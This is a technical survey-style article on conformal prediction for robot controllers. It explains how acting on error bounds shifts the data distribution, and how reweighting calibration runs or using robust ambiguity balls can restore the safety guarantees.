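# When a controller acts on conformal predictions: the distribution shift it causes and how safety guarantees can be repaired

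## How a conformal error bound becomes a safety claim for a controller

Conformal prediction attaches an error bound to the output of a predictive model. It works for any model and makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. The user measures the model's errors on data it has never seen, sorts them by size and picks one near the top of the list as the bound. The error on the next item will be no larger than this bound with a chosen probability, say 90%. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced the method in 1999, and machine-learning researchers have since adopted it widely because neural networks rarely come with trustworthy error estimates.

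A self-driving car may use one neural network to predict where the pedestrians at a crossing will walk and another to detect obstacles in a camera image. A planner then uses these predictions to steer the car. If the predictions come with an error bound of 60 centimetres, the planner can keep an extra 60 centimetres of distance, and a short proof turns the error bound into a claim about collisions.

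The probability holds only if the next item resembles the held-out ones, called the calibration data. But a car that keeps an extra 60 centimetres of clearance drives differently from the car that gathered the data, and pedestrians may walk differently around it. Acting on the bound changes the errors, so the bound may no longer hold. Researchers have tried to repair the resulting safety claim with tools that date from 2019 onwards, and judging their repairs requires identifying which part of the claim fails.

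### From ranked errors to a bound

Nearly all of this work uses split conformal prediction, which gets its name from splitting the data in two: one part trains the model and the other calibrates it. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, reduce the procedure to a few steps. It starts from a nonconformity score, a single number for how wrong a prediction was. For a pedestrian the obvious choice is the distance in metres between the predicted position and the actual one. The user computes this score on each of N held-out items, sorts the results into s_(1) ≤ s_(2) ≤ … ≤ s_(N), and chooses a failure probability α. The bound is then

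q = s_(k), with k = ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. With N = 1000 and α = 0.1 the product is 900.9, so k = 901, and the bound is the 901st smallest of the thousand errors. The probability that a new score falls within the bound goes by the name of coverage.

The 901st smallest of the thousand old scores bounds a new score with a probability that depends only on ranks. If nothing sets the new score apart from the old ones, it is equally likely to hold any of the 1001 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). It is therefore among the lowest 901 with probability 901/1001, or just over 90%, and this happens exactly when it does not exceed the 901st smallest old score. Because the argument doesn't use the sizes of the errors, their distribution can have any shape. Without ties, coverage is also at most 1−α+1/(N+1), so in this example it lies between 90% and 90.1%,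 and the bound is only slightly conservative.

The bound q is still valid when the model is poor, but the model's large scores make q large, and it may be too large to be useful for steering. If there are so few calibration data that k is larger than N, there is no kth smallest error to pick, and the only valid bound is infinity. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey of the method's uses in control, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) show that a finite bound needs N ≥ (1−α)/α. This means at least nine calibration items for 90% coverage and ninety-nine for 99%.

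The condition that nothing sets the new score apart is called exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define a collection of random variables as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent draws. Their example is a pair of bits in which 01 and 10 each have probability 3/8 while 00 and 11 each have probability 1/8. The bits are dependent, but swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Exchangeability excludes a systematic difference between old items and new. If the new score comes from another distribution, it is no longer equally likely to take every rank, and the figure 901/1001 does not apply to it.

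A controller needs more than one correct prediction. It predicts at every time step, and a collision at any step is a collision. The steps within a run cannot serve as separate calibration items, because a pedestrian's position now depends on where that pedestrian was half a second ago. Whole runs, on the other hand, can be independent of each other. The usual device is therefore to give each run one score, its largest error:

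s = the maximum of |ŷ_t − y_t| over all times t in the run,

where ŷ_t is the predicted position and y_t the actual one. If the largest error is within q, so is every other error, and a single use of the rank argument covers the run from start to finish. N then counts runs, not time steps. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use this score. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, take the maximum over the surrounding agents as well, with a separate score for each number of steps the predictor looks ahead.

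Another way to cover a whole run is to calibrate each time step separately and divide the failure probability among the steps. In a run of H steps, each step gets α/H. The chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, so the total stays within α. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses this method. Its simulation of a robot among three pedestrians had α = 0.05, H = 20 and 2,000 calibration runs, so the bound at each step was the 1,996th smallest of 2,000 errors. A maximum score at the same α would use the 1,901st smallest of 2,000 run maxima. The step-by-step bounds held in 498 of 500 fresh runs, or 99.6% against the required 95%, so they were considerably wider than necessary. One advantage of dividing the probability is that the bound can be tight for the near future and loose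 for the far future, whereas a plain maximum gives the same radius throughout.

### A guarantee on average, or for the calibration set in hand

The 90% in the rank argument is a marginal guarantee, meaning that it averages over the randomness in both the new run and the calibration runs. Checking such a guarantee by experiment takes many repetitions, each with fresh calibration data, a newly computed q and one new test run. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues includes such a check, with a simulated robot that reads target positions from noisy sensors. In 500 repetitions at the 95% level, coverage was 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% with calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000.

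In practice, an engineer collects one calibration set, computes one q and lets the robot run on it for months. If the pedestrians in the recordings were unusually calm, q is too small on every run. The true coverage is fixed but unknown for a given calibration set, and it varies from one set to another. For independent runs with continuous scores, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it follows a Beta distribution (a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1) with a mean of about 1−α and a spread that shrinks like 1/√N. For α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about three percentage points with N = 100 runs and slightly under one with N = 1000. Even with 1000 runs, a little less than half of all calibration sets give a bound whose true coverage is below 90%, and one in twenty gives less than about 88.4%.

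A calibration-conditional guarantee handles this with a second probability, δ. Except in a fraction δ of calibration sets, the bound that the engineer actually computed has coverage of at least 1−α. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that the ordinary method delivers this if one aims somewhat higher. The engineer replaces α by

ᾱ = α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2N))

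and takes the score of rank ⌈N(1−ᾱ)⌉. The correction comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the share of successes in N independent trials can stray from its expected value. For N = 1000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 it equals 0.0387, so ᾱ is 0.0613 and the rank is 939. Moving from the 901st error to the 939th buys 95% confidence that this particular q covers at least 90% of future runs.

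How many metres this adds to the error bound depends on how far apart the largest errors lie. With 100 runs, the correction alone is 0.122, which is more than α, so no valid rank exists; the formula needs about 150 runs to give one. With 10,000 runs, the conditional rank is 9,123 and the marginal rank is 9,001, a gap of little more than one percentage point. Vovk remarks that Hoeffding's inequality is also rather crude, and his exact version uses the binomial distribution directly. For the thousand runs above, the exact version allows the bound to be set as low as the 916th error. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also builds its threshold from the binomial distribution.

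The conditional guarantee assumes that the data are independent draws from one distribution. Exchangeability alone is not enough, because the proof requires the quantiles of the calibration scores to be close to the true quantiles. The δ accounts only for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative calibration sample. Neither kind of guarantee applies when the new run comes from a different distribution.

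### From the bound to a safe plan

Lindemann and colleagues, for example, use q in a planner based on model predictive control (MPC). At every time step, the controller solves an optimisation problem to plan several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, then observes the scene again and replans. The optimisation minimises a cost, such as a penalty on speed, while keeping the robot at least b + q from a pedestrian's predicted position at each planned time step. Here b is the safe separation and q is the conformal bound for that prediction.

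The constraint is sound because of the triangle inequality. Write x for the robot's position, ŷ for the pedestrian's predicted position and y for the actual one. Then

|x − y| ≥ |x − ŷ| − |ŷ − y| ≥ (b + q) − q = b.

The left-hand step is geometry. The right-hand step uses the constraint for the first term and the error bound for the second. With b = 0.5 metres and q = 0.6 metres, the robot plans to stay 1.1 metres from the predicted point, the pedestrian may turn up 0.6 metres closer than that, and half a metre remains. (The paper allows for other safety constraints too. If the constraint function changes by at most L per metre of movement by the pedestrian, the allowance becomes Lq, and for plain distance L is 1.)

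The safety claim combines a statistical premise with a deterministic implication. The premise is that, with probability at least 1−α, the prediction error stays within q for the whole run. The implication is that if the error stays within q, the robot keeps its distance from pedestrians. Together, they guarantee that the robot keeps its distance with probability at least 1−α. The implication holds however the pedestrians behave, so all of the uncertainty comes from the premise.

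Other control problems yield claims of the same form. In the survey's sensor example, the robot has to come within 0.6 metres of two places whose locations it knows only from noisy readings. The planner aims to come within 0.6 − q of the measured locations, so by the triangle inequality the robot comes close enough to the true ones if the readings are off by at most q. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) deals with errors in the robot's model of its own motion. One of its controllers relies on a control barrier function, a function of the state whose sign marks the safe set and whose rate of change the controller constrains. If the controller allows for a model error of r, and the actual error along the run never exceeds r, then a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. The proof uses calculus rather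 than the triangle inequality, but as with the pedestrian planner, the error bound is the premise and safety follows from it.

The proof for the pedestrian planner needs two further conditions. Lindemann and colleagues assume, without proving it, that the optimisation has a solution at every time step. They also formally assume that the robot's control inputs and path do not change the distribution of the pedestrians' trajectories. They argue that this roughly holds for a car that drives conservatively enough for pedestrians to behave as they otherwise would. Under this assumption, it doesn't matter who recorded the calibration data or what any robot was doing at the time. The recorded pedestrians and the ones now in front of the car come from the same distribution, so the scores are exchangeable and the safety claim follows.

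Their simulations agree with the theory but are a weak test of it. With three pedestrians, the replanning controller had an average cost of 367 over 500 test runs, compared with 414 for a controller that fixed its whole plan at the start. In CARLA, a driving simulator, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians and violated the safety distance in one of 100 test runs, where α = 0.05 would permit about five. But the pedestrians followed prerecorded trajectories, so they could not react to the car. The Carla test therefore assumes that pedestrians don't respond to the car, and it can't show whether real pedestrians would satisfy that assumption. The CARLA controller also departed from the theorem in places. It used slack variables to relax the distance constraint when no plan would otherwise exist. And although a run had 60 steps, they divided α among only 30, because they had just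 1,500 calibration runs.

### Where deployment breaks the premise

If the pedestrians react to the controller, their behavior depends on its policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. We write π_r for the policy of a planner that keeps a margin r for prediction error. There is no q before the first calibration, so the data have to come from some starting policy π_0, such as the same planner with no margin. Calibration on those runs yields q, and the engineer then deploys π_q. The engineer has established the premise of the safety claim for runs under π_0, but the claim needs it to hold for runs under π_q. If the two policies lead to different error distributions, the calibration runs and the deployment runs are not exchangeable, and a larger calibration set doesn't help because it only estimates the wrong quantile more precisely.

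Collecting new data under π_q does not obviously solve the problem either, because the new data give a new bound, the new bound calls for a new policy, and the same problem arises again. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in their 2025 paper and describe the circularity more precisely in their 2026 paper. The textbook guarantee covers a policy that was fixed before calibration, but to be useful, that policy would already have to enforce the margin that calibration will produce.

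Changing the controller's policy can change the prediction errors in several ways. The most familiar is that other agents react. A pedestrian who would cross in front of a slow car may wait when the car speeds up, so data collected around slow cars are a poor guide to how pedestrians behave around faster ones. Binny and Dixit call this an endogenous distribution shift, since it comes from the designer's own change to the controller rather than an outside cause such as the weather. Lindemann and colleagues had already noted that a robot too close to a pedestrian may alter how the pedestrian walks, but they left a thorough treatment to later work. The shift is harder to avoid in teams of robots because, as *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* observes, a new margin changes both the control policies and the distributed algorithms that coordinate them.

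A robot operating alone can also face a distribution shift, because its model of its own dynamics may be accurate in some states and poor in others. A controller with a larger margin visits different states and applies different inputs, and the calibration data do not bound the model's error there. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional system that is certain to stay safe under the calibration policy but, for suitable settings, is certain to become unsafe once the controller adopts the conformal margin.

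A controller can also cause distribution shift through its sensors, because a camera's errors depend on its position. A robot that passes farther from an obstacle sees it from new angles and distances. In the survey's sensor example, the noise is the same everywhere, so the robot's path cannot affect it, but the survey notes that measurement error might well grow with distance from the target. In that case, the plan affects the size of the errors. Binny and Dixit credit the term "closed-loop distribution shift" for this kind of effect to Mei and colleagues, who studied perception systems coupled to a safe planner in 2025.

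The deterministic implication from bounded prediction error to safety still holds when the controller changes how pedestrians behave, because the triangle inequality doesn't depend on their behavior. If the error under the deployed policy stays within its margin r with probability 1−α, the planner is safe with that probability, by the same short proof as before. Only the statistical premise needs repair, and it must hold for the policy that is actually running. One could weight the old runs by how much more probable each is under the new policy, recalibrate repeatedly until the margin stops changing, or prove a limit on how much the errors can change.

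An invented example with a single number in it is enough to follow what such repairs do. A delivery robot moves among pedestrians and keeps a margin of r metres. Suppose that the more room the robot takes, the harder the pedestrians are to predict, because they hesitate or step around it, and that the true 90% quantile of a run's largest prediction error is

T(r) = 0.6 + 0.25r metres.

In practice nobody knows this function, and the engineer sees only samples of errors at the margins the robot has tried. The first recordings use r = 0. With plenty of data, the calibration returns T(0) = 0.6 metres, which the engineer deploys as the margin. At that margin the true quantile is 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75 metres, so the bound is 15 centimetres short.

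The probability that the error stays within 0.6 metres has dropped below 90%. One quantile does not determine how far below, because that depends on the rest of the error distribution. A weaker claim still holds. With b = 0.5, the robot plans to stay 1.1 metres from the predicted positions. In 90% of runs the error is at most 0.75 metres, so the separation is at least 0.35 metres, rather than the 0.5 metres the engineer promised.

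The shift can also make prediction errors smaller. Pedestrians with plenty of room may walk straight on, which makes them easier to predict. In the running example of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a car starts with a deliberately cautious radius of 2 metres, and the pedestrian may turn out to stray less than that. If the slope in the invented example were −0.25, the true quantile at a margin of 0.6 would be 0.45 metres. The safety claim would then be true, but the robot would be taking detours to keep 15 centimetres of margin that it does not need. In a crowd, a robot with too wide a margin may find no admissible plan and stop, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. The planner's safety theorem assumes a feasible plan at every step, so an oversized margin can also void the guarantee. We cannot tell from π_0 calibration data alone whether the errors will grow or shrink.

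## Reweighting calibration data by likelihood ratios, from 2019

Recordings made under π_0 can still yield a bound for π_q if the engineer knows how much more or less likely each recorded run would have been under π_q. The engineer weights each run by this likelihood ratio in the ranking, so runs that are more likely under π_q count for more. Statisticians had long corrected averages this way. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extended the correction to conformal bounds.

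### The weighted quantile

The theorem covers covariate shift, in which the mix of situations changes but the outcome of any given situation follows the same distribution as before. Suppose that 80% of an engineer's 1,000 recorded crossings were quiet and 20% were crowded, and that the robot now moves to a district where the split is even. People in a crowd still walk as they did before. The likelihood ratio w is a situation's frequency now divided by its frequency in the recordings, which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a quiet crossing and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a crowded one.

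Ordinary conformal prediction gives each of the N old scores, and the unseen new one, the same probability 1/(N+1). The weighted version gives old score i the probability

p_i = w_i / (w_1 + … + w_N + w_new)

and puts the remaining probability, w_new divided by the same sum, at infinity, because nobody knows the new score yet. The bound q is the smallest score at which the accumulated probability reaches 1−α. If every weight is 1, this is the old rule with rank ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉.

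To see why this works, suppose we know all N+1 runs but not which one is new. Under exchangeability, each run is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the chance is proportional to the run's likelihood ratio, so the new score is a draw from the N+1 scores with the probabilities above. Placing the unknown score at infinity can only raise the quantile. Coverage is therefore at least 1−α, provided that every situation that can occur now could also have occurred in the recordings. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so it is enough to know w up to a constant factor.

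The weight at infinity protects against situations that are rare in the recordings. If the new situation's share of the total weight exceeds α, the old scores have a total probability below 1−α, so the bound is infinite, which is correct but useless for steering.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of NASA airfoils, with five input variables and 5,000 random splits of the data. They created the shift by resampling the test points so that some inputs became more common. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted points on average, and weighted intervals covered 90.8%. When they instead estimated the likelihood ratios, using the odds from a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones, average coverage was 91.0%.

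Coverage varied more from split to split than it does without a shift. A few heavy runs dominate the weighted ranking, so the data are worth less than their number suggests. A common rule of thumb for their worth is the effective sample size,

N_eff = (w_1 + … + w_N)² / (w_1² + … + w_N²).

The thousand crossings above have an effective sample size, N_eff, of 640. In the airfoil experiment, coverage under the weighted method varied almost exactly as much as it did under ordinary conformal prediction with only N_eff calibration points and no shift.

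### When the calibration data choose the policy

In the district example, the robot's calibration data did not affect where it went next, but when a planner uses q as its margin, those data help determine its next run. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, studied this dependence under the name feedback covariate shift. Their main example is a protein engineer who trains a model on measured proteins and then uses it to propose a new one, but they also list autonomous driving as an example. In their definition, the training data are independent draws, the whole data set determines a new distribution of inputs, and the test input is drawn from that distribution. The distribution of outcomes for a given input stays the same.

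Their weight for each old data point i is a ratio. The numerator is the probability (or density) with which the design procedure would have proposed input i if point i had been the test point and the actual test point had been in the data set. The denominator is the probability (or density) of input i in the original data. With these weights, coverage is again at least 1−α, as long as the original data could have contained any input that any possible data set might lead to. The method takes a lot of computation, since in general the engineer must retrain the model for every omitted point and every candidate outcome.

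For a planner, this part of the problem is mild. Swapping one calibration run for another moves the kth smallest score at most to an adjacent place in the ranking. With a thousand runs, neighbouring scores are usually close, so if the planner's behaviour varies smoothly with its margin, the counterfactual policies are almost the same as π_q and the weights are close to the ordinary ones. Fannjiang and colleagues observe the same of learning algorithms that are insensitive to single data points.

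The two problems differ in one respect. Their theorem gives a valid bound for whatever the engineer has designed, but the design doesn't have to respect that bound, whereas a planner's policy does. For the delivery robot with T(r) = 0.6 + 0.25r, correctly reweighting the first recordings to the policy with a 0.6-metre margin would give about 0.75 metres, and adopting that as the margin would create yet another policy.

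A planner acts at every step, the pedestrians respond, and their response affects its next action. The weight therefore has to be computed for the whole run rather than for a single input.

### The likelihood ratio of a run

Write a_t for the robot's action at step t, x_t for the state of the scene, and h_t for everything observed up to that step. Under a policy π, the probability of a run of T steps is

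P(x_0) · π(a_0 | h_0) · P(x_1 | h_0, a_0) · π(a_1 | h_1) · P(x_2 | h_1, a_1) ⋯

The P terms describe the scene, including how pedestrians respond, and the π terms describe the robot. Assume that pedestrians respond to what the robot does and not to the rule behind it, so that the same history and the same action lead to the same distribution of next states under either policy. Dividing the probability of the run under the new policy by its probability under the old one then cancels every P term:

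w(run) = the product over t = 0, …, T−1 of π_new(a_t | h_t) / π_old(a_t | h_t).

If the old policy brakes at some moment with probability 0.2 and the new one with probability 0.3, a run's weight is multiplied by 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, if the robot braked at that moment, and by 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, if it didn't. The engineer doesn't need a model of pedestrians, however strongly they react, but must know the probability each policy assigns to each recorded action. The cancellation fails if people adapt to the policy itself, for instance if residents learn over some weeks that the new robots always give way and start stepping out in front of them.

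The formula does not work for the planner of the previous section, because model predictive control normally returns a single action for a given scene. Where the margin affects the plan, π_0 and π_q choose different actions, so π_0 gives the action of π_q probability zero. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such ratios, points out that no ratio exists for the whole run if the target process can make even one transition that the data process cannot. Reweighting the recordings cannot fix this, because they contain no examples of the missing behaviour.

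The recorded policy must therefore be random and sometimes do what the new policy would do. If there are only a few actions, this is enough, and the new policy can be deterministic. With continuous actions such as steering angles, the new policy must be random too, because any exact angle has probability zero under the recorded policy. An engineer can add Gaussian noise to both planners' outputs, but then the robot moves randomly near people while it collects data, and the safety proof must account for the noise.

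How much noise is enough? Suppose that both policies add noise with standard deviation σ and that their intended actions differ by d at every step. The logarithm of one step's ratio then has a normal distribution with variance (d/σ)². If d is a fifth of σ, the variance is 0.04. Over 50 independent steps the variances add up to 2, and the weight of a run is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm is normal. For lognormal weights with log-variance v, the effective sample size is close to N·e^(−v). A thousand runs are worth about

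1000 · e^(−2) ≈ 135.

With 100 steps they are worth 18. If the intended actions differ by two fifths of σ instead of one fifth, the log-variance over 50 steps is 8 and the formula gives less than one run. More generally, Chen and colleagues state that when steps are independent, the mean squared weight of a run is the mean squared ratio of one step raised to the power T, so it grows exponentially with the length of the run. The logarithm of the ratio need not be exactly normal at each step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the central limit theorem makes the weights of long runs roughly lognormal under mild conditions.

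The same survey shows that an effective sample size estimated from the recordings can be too high. In a simulation with 100,000 episodes, the estimated variance of the weights was lower for 64 steps than for 32, although the true variance can only grow with the number of steps. Episodes with enormous weights were so rare that none appeared in the sample, and their absence can make an inadequate data set look adequate.

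### Experiments with changed policies

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) covers single decisions. In a contextual bandit, a system sees a situation x, picks one action a and observes an outcome y. The paper's method, COPP, predicts y under a new policy from data gathered under an old one. It weights each calibration point by the probability of y given x under the new policy, divided by the same probability under the old one. Both probabilities are averages over the possible actions, so computing them requires a model of how outcomes depend on actions. COPP learns this model from data, along with the old policy if it is unknown, and approximates the averages by sampling actions. If ŵ is the estimated weight and w the true one, coverage is at least 1−α minus half the mean of |ŵ − w| over the old data.

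In a simulation with four actions and 5,000 calibration points, the coverage of ordinary 90% intervals fell to 87% and then 85% as the new policy moved away from the old one, while COPP stayed at 90% and 91%. At the largest shift, COPP's intervals were only about 11% longer on average (9.97 against 9.00). Prediction intervals taken directly from the learned outcome model covered only 87% there, so using the model only to compute the weights hurt coverage less than taking the intervals from it. Reweighting can also remove a safety margin that a robot doesn't need. On a Microsoft data set of website recommendations, the shift made ordinary conformal sets too cautious, raising their coverage from 91% to 96%, while COPP stayed between 89% and 91%.

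*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to whole trajectories of several agents, one or more of which change their policy. Its method, MA-COPP, predicts the actions of the agents whose policies change as part of the trajectory. This gives exactly the product of action probabilities derived above, which contains no model of the other agents.

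In the district example, the robot could see whether a crossing was crowded before it predicted anything, so it knew the weight to place at infinity. The weight of a run depends on actions that haven't happened yet, so each conceivable future has its own weight and its own bound. COPP can try 100 values of a single number, but MA-COPP predicts up to 72 coordinates at once, which have too many combinations to try. Kuipers and colleagues observe that the largest weight among the admissible futures would give one bound that is valid for all of them. They search for this weight by simulating the new policy in a learned model of the environment. If the search misses the true maximum, it returns a smaller weight and the bound may be too small, so the formal guarantee holds only if the search succeeds.

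They tested MA-COPP in a simulation where three agents spread out over three landmarks, and one of them switched to a policy that chose "down" with an extra probability of 0.1 to 0.3. The target was 95% coverage. Coverage dropped by up to 20% with ordinary conformal prediction, while MA-COPP met the target up to an extra probability of 0.2 and then fell somewhat below it, because the search had underestimated the largest weight. For predictions 12 steps ahead, between 1% and 7% of test cases received an unbounded region because the weights could become very large. The old policy chose each action other than its preferred one with probability 0.025, so at the largest shift a single "down" where the old policy preferred another action multiplied a run's weight by at least 12.

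Their other test was a simulated race between three one-tenth-scale F1TENTH cars, with predictions four steps ahead. The old policy acted randomly 20% of the time and the new ones 30% to 70%. Coverage with ordinary conformal prediction fell only from 94.3% to 93.0%, while coverage with MA-COPP stayed between 94.8% and 95.5%. But calibrating on the new policy's own data gave just 94.2% to 94.5%, so there was little lost coverage to restore. They also mention that larger shifts could make the guarantee trivial, and they left those results out. In both tests, the policies were random by construction and the horizons were short. A run-level ratio works best under these conditions.

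*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) predicts a policy's long-run return from segments of a few steps, because weights over long segments are too hard to estimate. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) shortens the segment to a single step. The ratio then has two factors, one for how much more often the new policy visits a state and one for how much more likely it is to take the action in that state.

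They applied this to 192 recorded movements of a Franka robot arm, for which a fixed neural network predicted features of the next camera image. To imitate a change of policy, they drew calibration data that favoured small movements and test data that favoured large ones. At the strongest shift, ordinary 90% sets covered 55.0% of test movements. Exact weights brought coverage to 91.0% and learned weights to 90.9%, while the effective sample size fell from 500 to 73. The experiment shows how badly an uncorrected bound can fail, but it was an easy test of the remedy because both samples came from one pool, so every test movement was available for calibration, and the classifier that learned the weights had the correct mathematical form.

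The state factor would be hard to obtain, because finding out which states π_q visits requires running π_q or trusting a simulator. If the robot has already run under π_q, its prediction errors have been recorded too, and the engineer can calibrate on them without weights. The engineer must also combine single-step bounds into a claim about the whole run. If the engineer divides α = 0.05 evenly over 20 steps, each step needs at least 399 calibration items for a finite bound, even without a shift.

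### Estimated and unbounded weights

All the coverage guarantees so far are marginal. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, September 2026) studies coverage for the particular calibration set the engineer has. It analyses a simpler bound that leaves out the weight at infinity and uses only the N old scores. This suits a planner, which needs one number before the run begins. Without further correction, the bound under-covers for about half of all calibration sets, as an unweighted bound does. Pournaderi's remedy, like Vovk's, is to aim for coverage slightly above 1−α. The proof uses only the fact that weighting turns averages under the old distribution into averages under the new one, so it applies to weights for whole runs as well as for single inputs.

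The size of the correction depends on how large the weights can get. If no weight exceeds 4 and both α and δ are 0.05, a correction from Hoeffding's inequality needs at least 9,600 calibration items to give a finite bound. Bernstein's sharper inequality needs about 1,100. Pournaderi also shows that relying on the largest weight is often too pessimistic. In one example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the old population and 1% of the new one, so its members have weights of about 21. In earlier results, this had the same effect as making the dataset 21 times smaller. Instead of 21, the new analysis uses 5.2, the average weight among the most heavily weighted 5% of the new population.

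A lower bound in the same paper shows that the effective sample size is more than a rule of thumb. With bounded weights and enough data, any method of choosing the threshold will have coverage errors of the order of √(α(1−α)/N_eff) for some score distribution. The weighted quantile can have larger errors, depending on which runs have the most weight. In the lognormal example, Pournaderi's variance formula gives the same effective sample size as before, 135 runs, if a run's weight is unrelated to its prediction error. If the heaviest runs also have the largest errors, the effective sample size of the same thousand runs falls to about 27. The formula assumes bounded weights, so these figures are only indicative. The worse case is the plausible one for a planner, because if the new behaviour makes pedestrians harder to predict, the old runs that most resemble it will tend to have the largest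 errors.

When the weights are estimates, the miscoverage can grow by at most Δ, the largest gap between the true distribution of new scores and the one that the estimated weights imply. Errors in the weights that are unrelated to the scores do not increase miscoverage. In Pournaderi's simulations, logistic regression gave weights with an average error between 0.04 and 0.12, but Δ was at most 0.005. A more flexible kernel estimate had an average error of 0.69 and a Δ of only 0.003. However, it produced weights as large as 36 where the true maximum was 4, and the correction for weights of that size left no finite bound. Δ is unknown in practice, and Pournaderi proves that no procedure can find it from the calibration data and the estimated weights alone. A robot with two known random policies does not have this problem, because its run-level ratio is exact.

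Unbounded weights remain a problem, and Gaussian noise always produces them. If only the mean squared weight K² is known, the required correction is K/√(Nδ). For the lognormal example K² is e², or about 7.4, and with δ = 0.05 and α = 0.1 it takes nearly 15,000 runs to keep the correction below α. The alternative is to clip the weights, replacing every weight above some limit with the limit. The bound then applies to a slightly different distribution, and the engineer must add the resulting bias to the target level. In the example, a limit of 20 introduces a bias of at most 3.2 percentage points. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) gives a calibration-conditional guarantee of this kind for ratios learned from data. Mittal and Gupta clipped their learned weights at 5 without allowing for the bias, and coverage at the strongest shift dropped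 from 90.9% to 83.8%.

With a calibration-conditional bound, reweighting can also avoid the planner's circularity. Before looking at any scores, the engineer lists J candidate margins. For each one, the engineer weights the recordings towards the policy with that margin and computes a corrected bound that fails with probability at most δ/J. All J bounds then hold together with probability at least 1−δ, and any margin at least as large as its own bound is safe to deploy. For the delivery robot, a margin of 0.6 metres would fail this test, while a margin of 0.9 metres would pass if the sampling correction added less than 7.5 centimetres to the true quantile of 0.825 metres.

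The correction can be that small only if the candidate policy is close to the recorded one. A margin of 0.9 metres may change the robot's intended actions by several times the noise, and then even a very large set of recordings is almost useless. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) tunes the limit on the density ratio so that the new policy differs from the old one only as much as the data can support.

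## Widening the bound to cover a ball of distributions, from 2020

Robust conformal prediction needs less information than likelihood weighting, which requires knowing precisely how the new runs differ from the old ones. The engineer specifies only how far apart the distributions of old and new runs can be, then picks a bound large enough for the worst distribution within that distance. The set of all distributions within that distance of the calibration distribution is called an ambiguity ball, and the distance is its radius. The method requires knowing the radius, but it doesn't require a record of action probabilities or randomness in either policy.

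### The worst coverage in a ball

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, worked out the method for f-divergences, a family of distances that average some function of the likelihood ratio. Let P_0 be the distribution of the old scores, P that of the new ones, and w(s) the likelihood ratio of a score s. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0,

D_f(P‖P_0) = the average of f(w(s)) over the old scores.

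If the two distributions agree, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. Taking f(z) = z log z gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and f(z) = ½|z−1| gives the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event.

Suppose that a bound q covers a share β of the old scores. A new distribution can lower this coverage to z, and because f is convex, the cheapest way to do so is to scale all covered scores down by the same factor, z/β, and all uncovered ones up by (1−z)/(1−β). The divergence is then

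β·f(z/β) + (1−β)·f((1−z)/(1−β)).

The worst-case coverage function g(β) is the smallest z for which this expression stays within the radius. To guarantee coverage 1−α anywhere in the ball, the engineer chooses the level β at which g(β) = 1−α. The bound is then an ordinary quantile of the old scores, taken at level β, which is higher than 1−α. Since β depends only on f, the radius and α, the method still makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

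For total variation with radius τ, the function is simply g(β) = β − τ, so 90% coverage with a radius of 0.03 needs a level of 0.93. For a KL radius of 0.05 the level is about 0.969. At that level 3.1% of the old scores exceed the bound, and the worst distribution in the ball roughly triples this to 10%:

0.9·ln(0.9/0.969) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.031) ≈ 0.05.

With N calibration runs, the bound is the ⌈(N+1)β⌉-th smallest error. For a thousand runs, this is the 901st smallest error without a shift, the 931st for the total-variation ball, and the 970th for the KL ball. If N is smaller than β/(1−β), ⌈(N+1)β⌉ exceeds N and the bound is infinite. A finite bound therefore requires at least nine runs without a shift, 14 for the total-variation ball, and 31 for the KL ball.

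More data cannot always prevent an infinite bound. If the total-variation radius is at least α, the required level reaches 1, because a distribution in the ball can assign probability α to arbitrarily large errors. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) states this limit along with the total-variation formula. The KL divergence penalises large likelihood ratios heavily enough to keep the level below 1 at every radius. Cauchois and colleagues restrict their theorems to divergences with this property, which excludes total variation. The level can still be very close to 1. At a KL radius of 0.5, it is 0.99974, and a finite bound requires about 3,800 runs.

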